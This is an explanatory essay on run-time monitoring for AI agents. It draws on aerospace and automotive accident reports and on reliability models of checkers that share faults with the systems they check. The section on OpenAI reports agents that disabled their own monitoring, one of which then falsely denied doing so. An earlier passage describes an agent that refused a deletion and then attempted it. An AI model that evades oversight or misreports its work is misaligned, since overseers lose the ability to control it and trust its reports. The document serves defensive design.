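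Designers also have to decide how often a system checks itself. Physics limits how far a car's state can change in a tenth of a second, but an agent can go from harmless to harmful in a single step. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes a model that refused to delete a patient's record, called the request unethical and illegal, then read the database several times and tried to remove the record anyway. A check on only the model's first reply would have missed this. The paper proposes a Simplex-style interceptor that compares each action with the agent's declared intent, tested only by simulation on recorded failures. The recordings came from four tasks and from models as old as GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents fail this way, though the case for checking every action doesn't depend on that frequency.

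### Agents that try again

Simplex designers usually assume that the complex controller proposes one action at a time and that the switch accepts or overrides it. If a gate rejects an agent's proposal, the agent commonly tries another. Wan and colleagues show what this does to a gate that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* unsafe proposals is

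1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

This gives 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. An agent can therefore get an unsafe proposal through by retrying, even without malicious intent. The result also reverses the usual preference for independence. If the gate's errors on successive attempts are perfectly correlated, retrying gains the agent nothing, because a gate that rejected the first unsafe proposal will reject the rest.

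Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the gate certify a complete set of allowed actions before the agent proposes anything. For invoices, code could go through the purchase records each morning and list every payment that is due, with its amount and account. The agent can then propose whatever it likes, as often as it likes, but only payments on the list go through. The agent's own text must not influence the list, and the agent must have no other route to the bank. Under these conditions, and with a certified fallback, they prove that

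P(any violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_*T* + η

Each α is an upper limit on the risk that the list for that step contains an unsafe action, and η is the remaining risk that the safety case for the fallback is wrong. With 1,000 payments and a risk of 1 in 100,000 for each list, the total risk is at most 1% plus η. The bound stays the same if the company replaces the model halfway through the month, even with a hostile one. This is probably the most valuable benefit of run-time assurance for companies that change models several times a year. The drawbacks are that the agent can take only listed actions and that a false entry in the purchase records goes directly onto the list.

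### A monitor that uses the learned component's output

In all these designs, the monitor uses the output of the component it checks only as something to check. Bansal and colleagues, including Sha, challenge this separation. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a simple laser-based detector brakes the car if the learned system misses an obstacle. Geometry guarantees that the detector finds any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance, which sets a maximum safe speed. But the detector has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path.

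Synergistic Simplex passes information in both directions between the safety layer and the learned planner. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the planner the limits that the action broke, and the planner can propose one alternative. If that also fails the check, the safety layer takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is safe as long as the check never approves an unsafe action. A check that sometimes does would have Wan and colleagues' retry problem, but allowing only one retry keeps the effect small, raising a 5% error rate to at most 10%.

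The safety layer may use some of the learned system's output. Bansal and colleagues graph which functions depend on which, and classify each function by how it relates to the one the safety layer protects, here obstacle detection. The safety layer may use a function's output if that function and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, as with lane detection. It may not use anything that obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and its check. Bansal and colleagues leave the case of functions that depend on obstacle detection to later work.

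In simulations with an undetected obstacle in the neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten, and the version with lane information completed it in seven. Neither collided. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected system crashed every time and both protected versions stopped every time. In a separate simulator, being able to replan let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. The obstacles never moved and the sensors never failed, so these simulations test the principle but don't show how a real car would perform.

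The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection also fails, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex, according to Bansal and colleagues' formulas. Suppose a lane fault leads to a dangerous plan with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. When both detectors fail, the risk is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no safety layer.

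The main question is therefore how often both functions fail together, and the definition of independence doesn't settle it. Two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even if both depend on the same camera. In the experiment, both outputs came from one end-to-end neural network, so they very likely shared much of their computation. ISO 26262 would require an analysis of common causes of failure before they could be treated as independent.

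The rule against shared inputs is still useful for agents. Suppose a gate compares an account number with the supplier file. If it uses the number the model read from the invoice, and the model misread it, the gate is checking the wrong number. The gate should get the number from the payment call. The model's guess at which department ordered the goods might be acceptable if the payment doesn't depend on it and the gate uses it only to choose which manager to ask. But the same weights produced the guess and the payment after reading the same e-mail, so a fraudster who can influence one may be able to influence the other.

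## Accident and incident reports in which the check failed

Experienced engineers have built and approved checks that later failed in service. After the worst failures, investigators published detailed accounts of how a fault got past a design that had seemed sound. These accounts are the best available evidence of what a system and its check can share without anyone realising.

### Ariane 501: a backup with the same software

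The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a spare that the main computer would switch to if it detected that the active unit had failed. Both units had the same hardware and software and measured the same flight.

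About 37 seconds in, the spare tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down, so the spare did. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart. The self-destruct system then activated as designed.

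The conversion belonged to a function that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly resume an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the function to run in flight, but its designers kept it because the software had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large for its format.

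A limit on computing time contributed to the accident. The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload within a target of 80%. The target left a fifth of the processor's time free, but checks had to compete with everything else for the rest. The developers reasoned that the other three variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. A company could repeat this mistake by dropping a check on its invoice agent because "our invoices never exceed €10,000", and then giving the agent more suppliers to handle.

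The Board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to an identical spare makes sense when a chip breaks, but both units had the same design error, so the rule shut down two units with healthy hardware. Similarly, if a malformed invoice crashes an agent, it will probably crash a second copy of that agent too.

Testing could have exposed the error. The team had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 decided to use software models instead. The Board accepted the technical reasons but considered the decision risky. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

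The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, testing with real equipment and realistic flight data, and bringing in outside reviewers. It also recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. This last recommendation suits a rocket better than a payment system, because a rocket in flight cannot pause as a payment system can. Furniss reported that the new measures could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997.

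### Toyota: a watchdog and a disputed cause

Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Drivers of many makes have reported cars that accelerated on their own. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA to find out whether Toyota's electronics could be the cause.

According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), the main processor controlling the throttle had a watchdog timer and five fail-safe modes, ranging from limited pedal control to shutting down the engine. A second chip monitored the main processor.

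NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code. They also tested six cars whose owners had complained, exposing them to radio interference well above certification levels. They identified two hypothetical ways the electronics could open the throttle without recording a fault code. One required two particular faults in the pedal sensors, and the other was a malfunction of the main processor's software that the monitor did not detect. They found no path in the code that would cause such a malfunction, and concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

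Others left out that caveat. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." A Toyota executive quoted by WardsAuto said the system was designed and tested to ensure that such acceleration cannot occur in the real world.

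In October 2013, the District Court of Oklahoma County heard a suit against Toyota by Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz (*Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Michael Barr, a software engineer whose team had studied the source code for about 18 months, was an expert for the plaintiffs. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he argued that the car's protections were defective and had probably failed in the crash.

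The main processor ran 24 tasks, small programs that are all meant to keep running. Barr argued that a single flipped bit in the operating system's data could make one task die, meaning that it stops while the others continue. One task, which he called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle. It also contained all five fail-safe modes, and most fault codes depended on it. If Task X died, the task that drove the throttle motor could keep applying the last command. The monitor chip would still work, but it would have no information about what the driver wanted.

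According to Barr, a timer interrupt reset the watchdog, and the hardware triggers that interrupt at fixed intervals even if most of the tasks have died. Heartbeats from an agent's side thread have the same weakness. Barr listed what happened after each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog caught one death. For eight others, other mechanisms cut the fuel or stalled the engine, in some cases only after the driver moved a pedal. The remaining 15 deaths went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In one test where Task X died, a car with a set speed of 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for about 30 seconds.

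Barr and NASA disagree about facts as well as conclusions:

| Point | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| What resets the watchdog | The lowest-priority task, which stops running if the processor is overloaded | A timer interrupt |
| Flipped bits in memory | Hardware corrects single-bit errors | The main processor's memory has no such hardware |
| Throttle data | The software keeps several copies of throttle control variables | The target throttle angle has only one copy |
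| The monitor chip's code | Not among the code NASA reviewed, according to Barr | Reviewed by his team |
| Conclusion | Electronics are not a likely cause of large throttle openings | In this crash, a software failure is more likely than other causes |

Barr attributed some of these differences to wrong information NASA had received, including information about memory protection. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because he examined the code under confidentiality agreements.

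Barr's evidence is strongest on the design. The throttle calculation and its fail-safes run in one task, so a single failure can disable both, however rarely that happens. The vehicle tests show what can happen when a task stops running, but not how often this happens on the road. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He argued that restarting the car erased the evidence, and NASA had also observed that there was no way to capture the software's state before an event. The two sides agree that the main concern is an undetected malfunction of the main processor, but disagree about whether such a malfunction is realistic.

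The official response focused on other protections. The US Department of Transportation named sticking pedals and trapped pedals as the known causes, and NHTSA considered requiring event recorders and brake overrides in all cars. Barr argued that the monitor chip could have reset the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said the chip already had the signals, memory and processing time for this check, so adding it would have cost nothing extra per car.

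Barr also reported that Toyota had never reviewed the monitor chip's code and did not have a copy, because a supplier had written it. Companies that rent a model to monitor their agents are in much the same position. They can't inspect the model itself, so they can only test it by planting bad payments and checking whether it flags them.

### Qantas 72: three good sensors and a flawed filter

The check on Qantas flight 72 failed even though the backups worked, unlike in the Ariane accident, where the backup had the same fault as the active unit. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), three separate units supplied the flight control computers with data such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle between the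 wing and the oncoming air.

The computers compared the three values for angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed greatly from the other two values, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt well with a single false spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the stored value expired. All three units depended on this one filter.

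At cruising altitude, the first unit began to send intermittent false values. Many of them probably arose because its processor mislabelled measurements, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive labelled as an angle of attack. Two minutes later, the computers responded to false angle-of-attack spikes by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most of the people who weren't wearing seat belts to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

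The faulty unit also had built-in test equipment, which flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid. But the unit kept sending false airspeeds and angles of attack marked as valid. None of the tests covered this kind of error in those measurements. The unit had shown the same fault in 2006, without any sudden dive, and each time it worked normally after a restart, so it would probably have passed a start-up test.

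Airbus first issued new crew procedures and then redesigned the filter. The unit's manufacturer committed to improving the built-in test but could do little to prevent the fault itself, because investigators never found the trigger. They judged a software bug, interference and several other causes unlikely, and could not establish whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

Independent sensors were therefore not enough, because the system still relied on a rule for when to trust them. Suppose a company's harness stops using a faulty supplier database for one minute and then starts using it again. If the database returns a wrong account number just as the minute ends, the harness will accept that number. A safer rule would keep the database out of use until it had given correct answers for some time, but more payments would have to wait.

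The accident also shows the value of seat belts, a simple safeguard that works independently of the computers. At least 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened, and injuries were substantially more common and more severe among people not wearing belts. A daily limit at the bank could protect a company in the same way, since it applies whatever goes wrong with the agent or its monitors.

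### Boeing 737 MAX: a second sensor that nobody used

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Its MCAS function, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack became too high, relied on one sensor without checking it against the other. According to Code7700, a website by a pilot, the two computers took turns, and although each had access to the other's data, the design did not allow it to use that data.

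Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. A replacement sensor on the aircraft had been out of calibration since an earlier repair, and nobody had detected the error. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020) gives the death toll of the two crashes as 346.

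In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, according to the US aviation regulator's summary of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020). The pilots could counter MCAS with a trim switch, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the pilots to counter with the control column alone.

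Boeing had intended an alert for disagreement between the two sensors to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. The pilots therefore had to recognise the fault from its effects, amid several other warnings caused by the same bad sensor. The FAA found that neither crew had been able to manage the situation effectively.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design's reliance on a single sensor. Several earlier steps could have prevented the accident, including a proper calibration check after the repair.

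Boeing made five main changes to the system:

- MCAS uses both sensors, and Boeing stated that it activates only if they agree.
- It activates once for each high reading, and cannot do so again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value.
- Its total authority has a limit that leaves the pilots enough control.
- The disagreement alert works on every aircraft.
- A new monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts down false stabiliser commands.

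The new monitor deals with a different fault, which the FAA and Boeing found while reviewing the whole system. They considered the fault extremely unlikely, but pilots would have had to react to it in time. The FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new software and crew procedures mandatory.

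With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. Boeing could accept this because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the function can stay off when the sensors disagree. Similarly, if the account number on an invoice differs from the one in the supplier file, an invoice agent's harness can hold the payment without determining which is right.

For an agent that pays invoices, a running total of its payments is the counterpart to the limit on MCAS's total authority. A clerk meant to catch the agent's errors is in a similar position to the pilots. If a payment goes out unless the clerk objects within a minute, the company is relying on the clerk to react in time.

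### OpenAI: agents that weakened their own monitoring

Unlike the faulty components in the earlier cases, an AI agent that can edit code and settings may be able to choose to change its monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that both happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not count them among its most severe incidents, which included an earlier breach of Hugging Face.

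According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent suppressed automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to stop the alerts. The other agent was moving a program to a new setting and removed the program's monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but read routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

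OpenAI has raised two possible explanations. One is what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly but does not aim to escape oversight. The other is a propensity to evade monitoring, which OpenAI is developing tests for. It does not yet have an explanation it finds satisfying. Two cases are too few to decide between them, and the false denial may not point to the second explanation, because an agent can misreport its own work for other reasons.

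OpenAI is also making it harder for models to disable monitoring, which should help under either explanation. For the invoice agent, the company can keep the monitor's settings and alerts under a login that the agent does not have. The monitor can also send heartbeats, regular signals that it is still running, to a separate machine. As the second case shows, the company can't rely on the agent to report whether its monitor is still running.

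### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented accident is enough to prove that a given fault can lead to harm. Ariane 501 proved that an identical backup can fail along with the system it backs up. The Toyota evidence is weaker. Barr's tests showed that a dead software task could lead to an open throttle, but nobody has proved that this caused a particular crash.

Estimating a failure rate also requires a count of the occasions on which the failure could have occurred, which aviation often has. The ATSB knew of three cases of the Qantas data fault in more than 128 million hours of operation, or about one in 43 million hours. It knew of one case, in more than 28 million flight hours, where the filter's flaw had affected the flight path. A rate based on a single case is very uncertain. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval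 runs from about one in 5 million flight hours to one in 1.1 billion.

Records of car accidents are harder to interpret. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, but found that complaints increased with publicity. Police records cover only some crashes, and warranty records stop when the warranty expires. The two cases involving OpenAI's agents come without a count of comparable runs, so the rate of such cases could be one in a thousand or one in ten million.

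Case reports also leave out most of the failures that checks prevent. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board observed that reviews in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands" of problems, few of which lead to a public inquiry. Suppose one company's monitor stops 199 of 200 wrong payments, and another's misses the only wrong payment its agent makes. Each company has one incident to report, although the first monitor missed 0.5% of wrong payments and the second missed 100%.

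This selection probably makes shared faults look more common than they are. When one unit fails and its backup takes over, the flight usually continues and there is no accident to investigate, whereas investigators may spend years on a fault that disables both. A company that wants to know its own monitor's miss rate therefore has to record both what the monitor catches and what it misses. It also has to plant known faults, because some real faults will escape both the monitor and the records.

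## Probability models of a checker that shares faults with what it checks

A company that plants known faults gets a miss rate for its monitor, but perhaps the wrong one. It wants to know how often a bad action gets through, which is the product of two numbers:

P(bad action gets through) = P(agent errs) × P(monitor misses | agent errs)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second number is the conditional miss rate, the share of the agent's errors that the monitor lets through.

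Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a month and gets 100 of them wrong. To test the monitor, the company plants invoices with swapped digits and wrong totals. The monitor misses 5% of them, so the company expects five wrong payments a month to get through. But perhaps only 60 of the 100 errors are slips of this kind, and the other 40 are payments on forged invoices that deceived the agent. If the monitor misses 5% of the slips and 80% of the forgeries, it lets through 3 + 32 = 35 wrong payments. Its conditional miss rate is then 35%, seven times the rate in the test.

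A monitor's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it catches failures. In a model by Strigini and Popov, which van der Meulen (2008) applied to run-time checks in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, a program and its checker can produce four outcomes: correct operation, a false alarm, a detected failure and an undetected failure. If an agent is right on 99% of payments and its monitor approves them all, the monitor is also correct on 99% of payments, but every failure goes undetected, so its conditional miss rate is 100%.

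### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include shared causes in the calculation. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that make the other components fail too. Engineers treat the remaining failures as independent. For two monitors that each miss a share *q* of bad actions,

P(both miss) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

If each of two monitors misses 5% of bad actions and 10% of those misses have shared causes, both monitors miss 0.5% of bad actions for shared reasons. They both miss another 0.2% (4.5% × 4.5%) independently, for a total of about 0.7%. If all their misses were independent, the total would be 0.25% (5% × 5%). Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call this way of separating shared and independent misses the de facto model for shared failures, because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

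Realistic values of β can be much higher than 10%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data from 1981 that put β between 7% and 40%. For the two monitors, that range gives a joint miss rate between 0.6% and 2.1%. He also cites a three-component system that needs two components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but has to stay below 0.5% with realistic shared causes.

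In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand looks for shared causes by separating the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. If two monitors fail because both read the same forged e-mail, the forgery is the root cause and the shared input is the coupling factor. Rausand enters each known shared cause in the calculation as a separate event, and uses a factor such as β for causes too numerous to list.

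The same reasoning applies to an agent and its monitor. Suppose 10% of the agent's errors have causes that also make the monitor miss them, and the monitor misses 5% of the others. The monitor then misses 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5% of the agent's errors. If it caught all the others, it would still miss 10%.

Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Better testing might remove shared and separate faults equally well, or mostly the separate ones. Suppose the company halves each monitor's miss rate to 2.5%. If β stays at 10%, the joint miss rate falls from 0.7% to 0.3%. If the shared misses stay at 0.5% of bad actions, β doubles to 20% and the joint miss rate falls only to 0.54%. Littlewood found little hard evidence for either possibility.

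### Eckhardt and Lee: some cases are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* that programs tend to fail together even when separate teams write them without any contact, because some inputs are harder than others. The beta-factor model can give the wrong impression that monitors with no shared cause of failure would fail independently.

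Their proof takes three steps, given here for monitors instead of programs. First, let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of a bad action *x*, meaning the share of all the monitors one might build that would miss it. Second, pick two monitors at random and independently. For that particular action, the chance that both miss it is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Third, average over all the bad actions that occur:

P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

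The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if failures are independent. The variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between cases, is never negative and is zero only if every case is equally hard. Independent development therefore gives independent failures only when difficulty doesn't vary, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Suppose monitors miss 90% of bad actions only 1% of the time, but miss the other 10% of bad actions 60% of the time. One monitor misses

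0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

and two monitors both miss

0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (60%)² = 3.6%

If the two monitors missed bad actions independently, both would miss 6.9% × 6.9% = 0.48% of them. The company would therefore have expected the second monitor to cut misses by 93%, but it roughly halved them. This is because a bad action that the first monitor misses has an 87% chance of being one of the hard ones, which raises the chance that the second monitor also misses it from 6.9% to 52%.

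*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an extreme example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. If failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.0034%. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that real programs also fail together.

Adding monitors helps less when they share faults than when they fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. They calculated that bringing failures below one in a billion would take five voting programs if failures were independent, and 17 with the spread of difficulty they assumed. They also showed that adding voters can increase failures if there are some inputs on which most programs fail. In the example above, three monitors that decide by majority miss 6.5%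 of bad actions, hardly fewer than one monitor alone. Nine miss 7.3%, and the figure approaches 10% as the company adds more, because the majority is wrong on the hard cases. If the company instead blocks a payment whenever any one of three monitors flags it, it misses 2.2% but gets the false alarms of all three.

The agent also errs more often on some cases than on others, so a test with planted errors can greatly underestimate the monitor's miss rate. Suppose 1% of invoices are hard, and the agent errs on half of those and on one in 1,000 of the rest. Hard invoices then cause 83% of its errors. If the monitor misses 1% of errors on easy invoices and 60% of errors on hard ones, its conditional miss rate on the agent's actual errors is 50%. A company that plants errors in randomly chosen invoices will measure a miss rate of 1.6%, because only about 1% of the planted errors will be in hard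 invoices.

An ordinary program always fails or always succeeds on a given input, but a language model may give different answers to the same question, just as a pump may start one day and not the next. Littlewood, building on work by Hughes from 1987, extended the theory to components that vary in this way, and the variance term is the same. Asking one model several times can therefore catch some of its misses, but it won't catch a forgery that the model accepts every time.

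Checkers with unrelated bugs can still fail together if the other rules in each checker hide those bugs on the same inputs. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* calls this error masking. Suppose two gates each hold a payment if any of several rules flags it. For 90% of bad payments, a bug in one particular rule makes no difference because another rule flags the payment. The other 10% depend on that one rule, which fails 20% of the time in each gate, independently. Each gate then misses 2% of bad payments and both miss 0.4%, ten times the 0.04% expected if the gates failed independently.

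### Littlewood and Miller: deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption. If methods A and B each have their own difficulty for every case, then

P(both miss) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

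Suppose half of an agent's bad payments go to a fraudster's account, and the other half pay a genuine supplier twice because the supplier sent two differently worded invoices for the same job. A language-model monitor misses 40% of the frauds, because it classifies forged e-mails as genuine, but only 2% of the duplicates. A code monitor that compares account numbers and invoice numbers with the records misses 2% of the frauds and 40% of the duplicates. Each monitor misses 21% of the bad payments overall.

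| Pair of monitors | Both miss |
|---|---|
| Two separately built language models | 8.0% |
| Two independent monitors | 4.4% |
| One language model and one set of rules | 0.8% |

This supports pairing a language model with ordinary code even if the code is no better on its own. But a negative covariance needs justification, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify one in a real application at the time. The one negative value they report came from a rather contrived experiment. They conclude more modestly that, if the methods are equally good, a mixed pair should on average do at least as well as two versions from one method, even when the covariance is positive.

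The argument for mixing methods assumes that they are equally reliable. If method B is much less reliable than A, it may fail so often on A's hard cases that two A's would do better. But two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can also outperform the two best ones, so a company that buys the three monitors that rank highest on a benchmark may get a poor combination. The argument also assumes that one working component is enough. With a majority vote among three, mixing methods can make the system worse.

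*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If a company corrects both monitors against the same list of past frauds, each will improve, but the frauds they still miss may overlap more.

### Littlewood and Rushby: a simple channel that may be perfect

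All these formulas for joint failure need a measure of dependence that is hard to obtain. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a special case that avoids this problem. It came from assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have none.

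Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. Let *p*_A be the chance that the complex channel A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and *p*_B the chance that the simple channel B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, because B alone can shut the reactor down. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, namely that B fails every time A does. The system therefore fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fact about its whole design and reveals nothing about whether A will fail today. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

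P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. This figure averages over engineers' uncertainty about whether B is perfect. There is a 99% chance that the true rate of joint failure is zero, and a 1% chance that it is as high as one in 1,000.

The multiplication works only because *p*_B describes the whole channel. If B merely had a low failure rate, its failures could fall on the same demands as A's, and the calculation would again have to include Eckhardt and Lee's variance or Littlewood and Miller's covariance. The checker therefore has to be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. Littlewood and Rushby want it to be very simple or to have a machine-checked proof, and preferably both. Even one failure in a final test disproves the claim, and the engineers must then replace the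 channel.

Shared causes still set a limit. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for faults common to both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for *C*, which raises the total in the example to about two in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels until *p*_A and *p*_B were each one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

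A similar formula covers continuous monitoring of a system, with a term for sensors and other mechanisms that the monitor and the system share. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power in flight because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty. The computer controlling the fuel could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A company would repeat this mistake if its harness ignored a simple payment rule whenever a more sophisticated monitor was running.

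A monitor can also work as designed and still do harm. On American Airlines flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset part of the electronics. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish a monitor's perfection from the fidelity of its rule, which is how well the rule matches the danger. Fidelity varies from case to case, so engineers can only assign it a reliability.

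### Whether a language model, a probe or a rule engine could be the simple channel

A language model cannot take this role because its owner already knows that it will miss some bad actions. That makes *p*_B equal to 1, so the bound is no better than for the agent alone. The model may still be a valuable monitor, but its owner has to show this by measuring its conditional miss rate. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the theory to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but a monitor that misses 5% of bad actions would hardly qualify.

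A probe looks more promising because it can be very simple. Many probes only multiply the model's activations by fixed weights, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. Engineers could prove that the code does this correctly, but not that the sum exceeds the threshold for every fraudulent payment, which is a question of fidelity. A probe that has missed even one bad action in testing is known to be imperfect. Because the probe reads the agent's own activations, an input that misleads the agent may also distort those activations.

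A small rule engine could qualify, but only for a narrow claim. "No payment exceeds the amount on the approved order" takes a few lines of code, and engineers can prove that the code enforces it or generate a monitor automatically from a formal rule. The engine can't guarantee that no payment goes to a fraudster, because no rule reliably recognises a forged document. It also has to stay small. If staff add an exception for a different supplier every week, each change requires a new argument that the engine is perfect.

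Fraud weakens the argument in another way. Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes that a flaw in B doesn't affect how often A fails. Conditions in a reactor don't change to exploit such a flaw, but a fraudster might discover that the rule engine ignores payments in a certain currency and then send forged invoices in that currency. The agent would then fail more often because of the engine's flaw, and the product would understate the risk. To keep the bound valid, the company would have to set *p*_A to the agent's error rate under such an attack, which could be close to 1.

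### What nobody has measured for agents

Kekatos and colleagues, among others, have published miss rates for single monitors on test suites, and other researchers have measured how strongly the errors of different models correlate. The probability models above need other numbers, which nobody appears to have published for the errors of an agent in everyday use.

| Input | What a company would need to estimate it |
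|---|---|
| Conditional miss rate | A sample of the agent's own errors, including those nobody noticed at the time |
| β | Records of several monitors on the same bad actions, with a cause for each joint miss |
| Variance of difficulty | Many monitors' verdicts on each bad action |
| Covariance between two methods | Several monitors of each kind, run on the same bad actions |
| Chance that a rule engine is imperfect | A proof or thorough analysis, and expert judgement of what it leaves out |
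| Shared causes, *C* | A list of everything the agent and the checker have in common, and a judgement of what the list omits |

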